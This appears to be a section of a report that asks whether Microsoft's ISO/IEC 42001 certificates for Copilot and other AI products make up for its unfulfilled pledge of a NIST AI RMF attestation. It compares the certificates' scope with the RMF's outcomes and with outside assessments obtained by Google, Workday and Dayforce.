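Since March 2025, outside auditors have certified a growing number of Microsoft's AI products against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The 2023 pledge did not require an audit, so in this respect Microsoft has done more than it promised. Whether the certificates make up for the missing contract clause depends on what the auditors check and how much of the company they cover.

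### How certification works

A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must set up an AI management system. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* defines this as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly.

The company first decides which products and activities the system covers. It writes an AI policy, sets objectives and assigns roles. It then assesses the risks of its AI, decides how to treat them, and assesses how each AI system could affect individuals and society. It keeps records, including technical documentation, test results, event logs and details of the data and tools it uses. It audits itself, senior managers review the results, and staff correct whatever failed.

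An outside auditor then checks whether the company does all this. *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the security firm Coalfire rehearses such an audit with its clients. In a series of interviews, assessors work through the standard's main requirements (clauses 4 to 10) and the controls in its Annex A. They report any gaps as major or minor non-conformities, so the client can fix them before the real audit.

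A certificate therefore means that the company manages its AI as the standard requires, not that a particular model gives safe answers. An auditor can check that Microsoft tests Copilot for harmful output and acts on the results, but the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful output.

ISO certificates usually last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each year between.

### Microsoft's certificates

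Microsoft's first certificate covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, and the related Copilot Chat. Bell (2025) announced it on 25 March 2025 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. The certifier was Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service. On 16 July, Microsoft (2025) announced another certificate from Mastermind, covering Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers use AI models, including OpenAI's.

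Auditors audited Copilot again in March 2026 and found no non-conformities and had no suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, which calls the result a recertification. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which better fits the usual three-year certification cycle. Microsoft had also carried out an internal audit in late 2025, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*.

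Between the two audits, GPT-5 became Copilot's default model, and customers gained the option to choose Anthropic's Claude models. Copilot could keep its certificate because the certificate applies to how Microsoft manages the product, whichever model it uses.

A clean audit is a good sign, but it could reflect excellent management or an undemanding auditor. The audit report, which Microsoft makes available through its Service Trust Portal, would help to settle which. *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*, by the consultancy EY, gives the fullest public description of the checks on Copilot. EY staff examined Copilot's impact assessments, tests for harm, safety filters and live monitoring before the first certificate. But EY was Microsoft's adviser and "alliance partner", not its certifier, and it published no test results.

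By September 2026 Microsoft listed nine certified products: Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat product, Security Copilot, Foundry, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the health assistant Copilot Health, Copilot Studio, and two versions of Dragon Copilot, one for radiologists.

The list omits several AI products that Microsoft describes in the same report, such as its general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1, its small agent model Fara-7B, Bing Image Creator and Browse with Copilot. It also omits the systems Microsoft builds for individual customers and the AI it buys from other companies for its own use. Microsoft introduces the list with the word "including", so other products may be certified. Foundry's certificate may also partly cover models that Microsoft offers there.

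Nine products is a small number for a company of Microsoft's size, but these are some of its most important AI products. Microsoft 365 Copilot alone has more than 15 million paid licences, according to CentrumXP. The certificates probably cover products used by a large share of Microsoft's business customers, but they fall well short of covering the whole company.

### How the standard compares with the AI RMF

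NIST publishes a crosswalk, a table that matches the AI RMF's outcomes to parts of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Microsoft as the crosswalk's provider. NIST reviews these tables before listing them, but it warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, so some details may differ from the published text.

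In the copy on NIST's site, Microsoft gives at least one counterpart for each of the framework's 72 outcomes, though some are much closer matches than others.

| AI RMF outcome | Counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Leadership and commitment; management review | Close |
| Map 5.1: the organisation identifies how likely and how large each impact is | AI risk assessment; impact assessment process | Close |
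| Measure 2.4: the organisation monitors systems in use | Monitoring and measurement; event logs | Close |
| Govern 1.6: the organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems | Records of data, tools, computing resources and staff | Partial |
| Measure 2.11: the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | Assessment of effects on individuals, groups and society | Loose |
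| Govern 1.7: the organisation retires AI systems safely | System operation and monitoring | Loose |

Where a certification requirement closely matches a NIST outcome, a certificate is good evidence that Microsoft meets that outcome for the certified product. To certify Copilot, Mastermind almost certainly had to check how Microsoft assesses the product's risks and monitors it in use.

The certificate is weaker evidence on fairness because the matching parts of the standard concern a written assessment of how a system might treat some groups worse than others. A company could write one without measuring whether the system does so. The certificate is also weaker evidence on Govern 1.7, which covers shutting a system down, because that provision's only counterpart in the standard concerns running one. Mastermind may have examined both subjects anyway, but the certificate alone does not establish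 that it did.

The partial match on inventories matters most for a company-wide pledge, because good records of the data and tools behind Copilot do not show that Microsoft keeps track of all its other AI systems.

Microsoft has already done much of the work needed for an attestation to the AI RMF. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) reports that the company matched every Annex A control to its practices for Microsoft 365 Copilot and explained how it meets each requirement. If Microsoft combined this control-by-control record with its crosswalk, it would have a first draft of an account of how Copilot meets each AI RMF outcome.

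### Companies with an outside assessment against the AI RMF

At least three other companies have paid for an outside assessment against the AI RMF itself. The earliest was Google, which hired Coalfire in late 2023 to assess Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building AI. This was within months of Microsoft's pledge. Pote and colleagues write that Coalfire turned the framework's subcategories into 72 assessment objectives and analysed each across the AI lifecycle. Coalfire also tested how ready Google was for ISO/IEC 42001 in the same project.

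Coalfire praised Google's risk scoring and its use of automated tests, human reviewers and red teaming to look for unfair output. Manfra and Godfrey, in *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, quote one of the assessors, who said that Google's AI principles "provide a mature foundation for AI development". Neither company's account gives the number of objectives Google met or calls the result an attestation. Coalfire's post also mistakenly swaps the framework's descriptions of Measure and Manage and labels a quotation from Govern 2.1 as Govern 3.2. These mistakes are a reason not to rely heavily on a promotional summary, though they don't prove that the assessment was careless.

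Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, obtained something closer to what Microsoft had promised. On 12 June 2025, Workday (2025) announced an "independent attestation of alignment" with the AI RMF, alongside an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Coalfire assessed Workday against the AI RMF, and Schellman issued the certificate. Coalfire's Mandy Pote said Workday had "a strong AI governance program" and had provided documents and evidence to support its account of its risk practices.

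Workday did not treat its ISO certificate as a substitute for the AI RMF attestation. It said it wanted both because the certificate demonstrates the quality of its overall governance programme, while the attestation validates its approach to risk.

Dayforce (2026), another maker of personnel software, announced the same pair in February 2026. It described its approach to AI as "enterprise-wide" but did not name the assessor.

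These cases show that a company can obtain an outside statement about the AI RMF even though NIST has set no pass mark. Workday and Dayforce sell a much narrower range of products than Microsoft, so their whole AI programmes are easier to assess. But Microsoft could have started with one platform, as Google did. The three companies announced their results in press releases and blog posts, which do not show whether any of them also put such a statement in its customer contracts.

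### Two documents that are not attestations

In 2025 Microsoft also filed a voluntary report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The OECD runs the reporting framework, in which companies answer a set list of questions in their own words, as Google's report shows. Such a report can describe how a company uses the AI RMF, but it is a public self-description, much like Microsoft's transparency reports.

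Microsoft's Compliance Manager, a tool for tracking compliance with laws and standards, includes AI RMF templates that customers use to assess their own organisations. A completed template may help a customer implement the framework, but it is not a statement by Microsoft about its own implementation.

### Whether the certificates are a fair substitute

There is a reasonable case for accepting the certificates. Under the pledge, Microsoft would have assessed itself, whereas Mastermind is an outside auditor that can report failures. Microsoft could not have promised this certificate in July 2023, because ISO did not publish the standard until that December. In *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* (2025), Bell calls the standard the "first certifiable and auditable standard for AI risk management". A bank deciding whether to buy Copilot would probably learn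 more from Mastermind's audit report than from a single sentence from Microsoft saying it was aligned with the AI RMF.

In the March 2025 announcement, Bell wrote that Microsoft's responsible AI programme is in line with the AI RMF and that the certificate confirms an independent check of how Microsoft manages Copilot's risks. But the statement about alignment is Microsoft's own. Mastermind certified Copilot against the ISO standard, so a customer cannot cite the certificate as an auditor's finding on the AI RMF.

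A bigger problem is that the pledge covered the whole company and its customers in general, while the certificates cover only certain products. The audits are some evidence about the framework's Govern function across Microsoft, because the company-wide arrangements that support Copilot, such as policies and training, also support other products. But they are little evidence about how teams map, measure and manage the risks of products outside the certificates' scope.

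The certificates also lack the contractual form that Microsoft promised. The table of standards in the May 2026 Product Terms omits ISO/IEC 42001, so those general terms would give customers no obvious basis for a complaint if Microsoft let a certificate lapse.

Microsoft did not present the certificate as a replacement for its earlier promises. Bell's announcement lists the company's AI Customer Commitments among the existing work that the certificate "builds upon", and those commitments include the June 2023 promise of an attestation.

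The certificates are therefore better evidence about the products they cover than the promised clause would have been, but they do not fulfil the promise to attest. Microsoft could have asked to be assessed against both the AI RMF and the ISO standard, since Coalfire assessed Google against both in a single project.
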